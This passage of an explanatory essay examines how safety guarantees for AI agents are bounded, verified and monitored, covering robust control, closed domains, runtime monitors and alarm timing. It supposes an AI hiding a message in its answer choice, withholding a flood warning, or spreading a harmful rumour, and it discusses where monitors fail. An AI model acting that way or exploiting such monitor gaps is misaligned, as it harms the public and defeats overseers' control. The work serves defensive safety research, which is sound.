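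Defenders of the framework consider it best suited to fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. They don't think it suits chatbots or problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Critics complain that defenders talk about closed domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, but about powerful general AI when asked why guarantees matter. Neither side claims that anyone can now verify a world model of an environment as open as ordinary conversation.

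#### Is verification mathematically impossible?

Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular systems, especially ones designed to be easy to check.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) makes the stronger claim that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour above a certain complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that produces it. But the theorem is about proving that a record is both safe and highly complex, and Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove high complexity, whether or not the record is safe. A verifier may still be able to prove safety alone. For example, a log of a million random messages is very complex, but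 a simple program can check that it contains no more than a million messages. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out proofs of amplification bounds.

### Putting a limit on what the model leaves out

Control engineers rarely have a complete model of a machine. In robust control, they use a simple model and treat everything it omits as an unknown component whose gain is below a stated limit. They then design a controller that works with every component within that limit.

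Suppose the model of the greenhouse omits a compost heap that gives off more heat as the air warms. Let δ be the most heat, in kWh, that the omitted parts can add for each degree of warming. If the agent uses B kWh and the temperature rises by y degrees, then

y ≤ 0.5 × (B + δy), and so y ≤ 0.5B/(1 − 0.5δ)

as long as y is finite and 0.5δ is below 1. This is the small-gain theorem again. With a budget of 10 kWh, the limit is 5 degrees if δ is 0, 6.25 degrees if δ is 0.4, and 50 degrees if δ is 1.8. If δ is 2 or more, the formula gives no limit.

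The engineer doesn't need to know that the compost heap exists, which is a great advantage over a model that has to be complete. But δ is itself an amplification bound, and testing can't establish it without a further assumption. For a machine, that assumption may come from physics, because a motor's power is limited. But the boiler switch has a gain of 30,000 degrees per kWh, and a limit high enough to cover it would make the bound vacuous.

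#### A controller that learns

Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed in 1985 that a learning controller can make omitted parts matter. An adaptive controller adjusts its own settings while it works, and engineers had proved that several designs would always remain stable. These proofs assumed that the model left out none of the machine's dynamics. In one of the examples that Rohrs and colleagues simulated, the model was

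dx/dt = −x + 2u

The simulated machine also had a component that responded about fifteen times faster than this and had almost no effect on slow movements.

Suppose the controller pushes x back towards zero with strength k, so that u = −kx. In the model, this is stable for every positive k. With the fast component included, the push arrives slightly late, and the machine becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17. A fixed controller with k = 5 would be safe. But the adaptive controllers could keep raising k while an error persisted, and a small, steady oscillation in the measurements was enough to raise k until the machine became unstable. Rohrs and colleagues traced the failure to parts of the adaptive loop with infinite gain.

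Parts of a system that a model omits may be harmless in ordinary use but become dangerous when the system keeps changing its behaviour, as an AI agent does when it learns or searches for better plans. Control engineers have developed ways to make adaptive controllers more robust, such as restricting how far their settings can move. Limiting how far an agent can depart from a trusted policy is a similar restriction.

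### Restricting the guarantee to a closed domain

An operator can also confine the agent to an environment whose rules someone has written down. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes world models built as programs for domains such as inventories and schedules. A language model writes each program from a list of rules. Software then runs the program on trial cases and accepts it if it never breaks stated conditions, such as a rule that stock can't fall below zero. In three simple test worlds, the accepted programs predicted every step correctly in all 24 trials of 20 steps. A language model that predicted one step at a time made at least one error in every trial.

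In a small domain of this kind, a computer can calculate ω(B) exactly by trying every sequence of actions and recording the largest impact. If the agent chooses among 10 actions at each step and its cap allows 6 steps, there are a million sequences. With a cap of 20 steps there are 10²⁰, which is too many to try, so someone would need a proof instead, perhaps using K and G.

The result applies to the real domain only if the program matches it. Schwoebel and colleagues, several of whom work for the company behind the software, acknowledge that their checks don't establish this. A program can meet all the stated conditions and still get the rules wrong. When a small language model wrote the programs, they all passed the checks, although none was correct in every branch.

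A bound proved for a closed domain also holds only while the domain stays closed. If the barrier around it fails with probability q, the impact may exceed the bound with probability q, however good the proof about what happens inside. In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that test environments it had assumed to be isolated were not, which is evidence that even simple assumptions about an environment can fail.

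Useful work also has to leave the domain eventually and become an input to the open world. Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI suggest accepting an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or withhold it, so it controls one bit of information. This very tight cap prevents the AI from hiding a message in its choice of answer, but one bit can still have a large effect if, for example, the AI withholds a flood warning.

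### Checking the assumption while the agent works

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend watching, while the AI system runs, for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a trusted backup if any appear. The guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, so it makes sense to keep checking the model, even though critics object that a monitor would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee.

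ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer introduced in 2014, does this systematically. It starts from a proof about a model of a machine and derives a test for successive measurements. As long as the measurements pass, the machine is behaving as the model allows, so the proof applies to it. If a measurement fails, a fallback controller takes over. In the greenhouse, the test might check that the air has warmed by no more than 0.5 degrees for each kWh used since the last reading, after allowing for the weather.

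Such a test compares the world with the model, not with the baseline, because nobody can measure a course of events that didn't happen. It also misses effects that the sensors don't record or that haven't appeared yet, such as a dormant fault in a software update.

The alarm also has to sound early enough. Suppose a deviation doubles every hour and it takes five hours to stop it. The deviation will grow 32-fold (2⁵) in that time, so the alarm must sound by the time it reaches 1/32 of the limit. In general, if the deviation doubles every d hours and stopping it takes s hours, the alarm must sound at or below

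limit × 2^(−s/d)

| Time needed to stop | Alarm level if the deviation doubles every hour | Alarm level if it doubles every half hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1/2 of the limit | 1/4 |
| 5 hours | 1/32 | 1/1,024 |
| 10 hours | 1/1,024 | About 1/1,000,000 |

An operator who checks only once an hour may notice the deviation an hour late, which lowers the alarm level from 1/32 to 1/64. The stopping time must also run until the deviation stops growing. Switching off the agent may take a second, but a rumour it started about a bank will keep spreading.

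Normal errors in the model limit how low the alarm level can be. If measurements routinely differ from the model by 1/20 of the limit, an alarm set at 1/32 of the limit would go off constantly. With one doubling an hour, growth from 1/20 of the limit to the full limit takes about 4.3 hours (2^4.3 is roughly 20), so the monitor is useful only if stopping takes less time than that.

The formula also assumes that the operator knows how fast deviations can grow, so monitoring itself relies on an amplification bound. If the deviation doubles every half hour instead of every hour, and the alarm is set at 1/32 of the limit, the deviation will reach 32 times the limit five hours after the alarm. And if a message opens a dam, the flood may begin before the monitor has anything to detect.

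But that bound only has to cover the stopping time, so it is much easier to satisfy. In a world where gaps double every two days, they grow by about 7 per cent in five hours, but by a factor of about 33,000 in 30 days.

Defenders of the framework make a similar argument for guarantees over short periods. In one design, an untrusted controller may act only while a backup controller could still return the system to safety. An operator could likewise give an agent a small allowance and renew it only after checking the results. But the operator must also correct any deviation before each renewal, or it will keep growing from one period to the next. Some changes, such as publishing a secret, can't be corrected.

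### The state of the work in 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, runs a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme aims to use fleets of AI agents to model and verify critical "cyber and cyber-physical systems", meaning software and the machines it controls. Its cybersecurity track was open for funding in September 2026. The examples Dalrymple and colleagues gave in 2024 ranged much more widely, from household robots to stabilising the climate.

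Software suits amplification bounds better than most other environments because engineers can read its code and rewrite it to refuse dangerous commands. ARIA funds mathematical work on languages for describing world models with several kinds of uncertainty. One active project concerns supermartingale certificates. A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average over time, so it can serve the same purpose for random systems as the stored-energy function V serves for predictable ones.

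Researchers are also looking for ways to verify the world models that agents learn. In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) explains that current methods for verifying agents as they learn either require an accurate model of the dangers or complete knowledge of the dynamics, or can't handle large domains. Delgrange writes that "such assumptions collapse" in open-ended settings, and proposes that an agent keep measuring how well its model fits the world and treat poorly explored areas as uncertified. For example, a warehouse robot's model might predict that a shortcut is safe, but the verifier would reject it because the robot has rarely been there and doesn't know about the forklifts.

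This could also be a sensible way to adjust a resource cap, by allowing more resources in well-explored areas. But exploration, like testing, can't establish a bound by itself. Delgrange presents the proposal as a research agenda, not a finished method.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and conclude that a world model's predictive accuracy alone doesn't establish safety. One reason is that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. If a model understates the gain of a few inputs, an agent that plans with it may favor those inputs.

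Zou (2026) adds in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* that the assumptions and uncertainty limits behind a safety claim often remain outside the model. A model may have learned that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how worsening visibility affects safety. An amplification bound requires knowledge of how changes affect outcomes, because it concerns what happens when an agent intervenes.

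Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* recommends validating a learned environment for each intended use before anyone relies on it. The paper says developers should establish where the model stops being reliable, what the system does at that point, and whether someone has independently tested the model's results against real conditions. It calls rigid rules premature because the science of evaluating world models is still incomplete.
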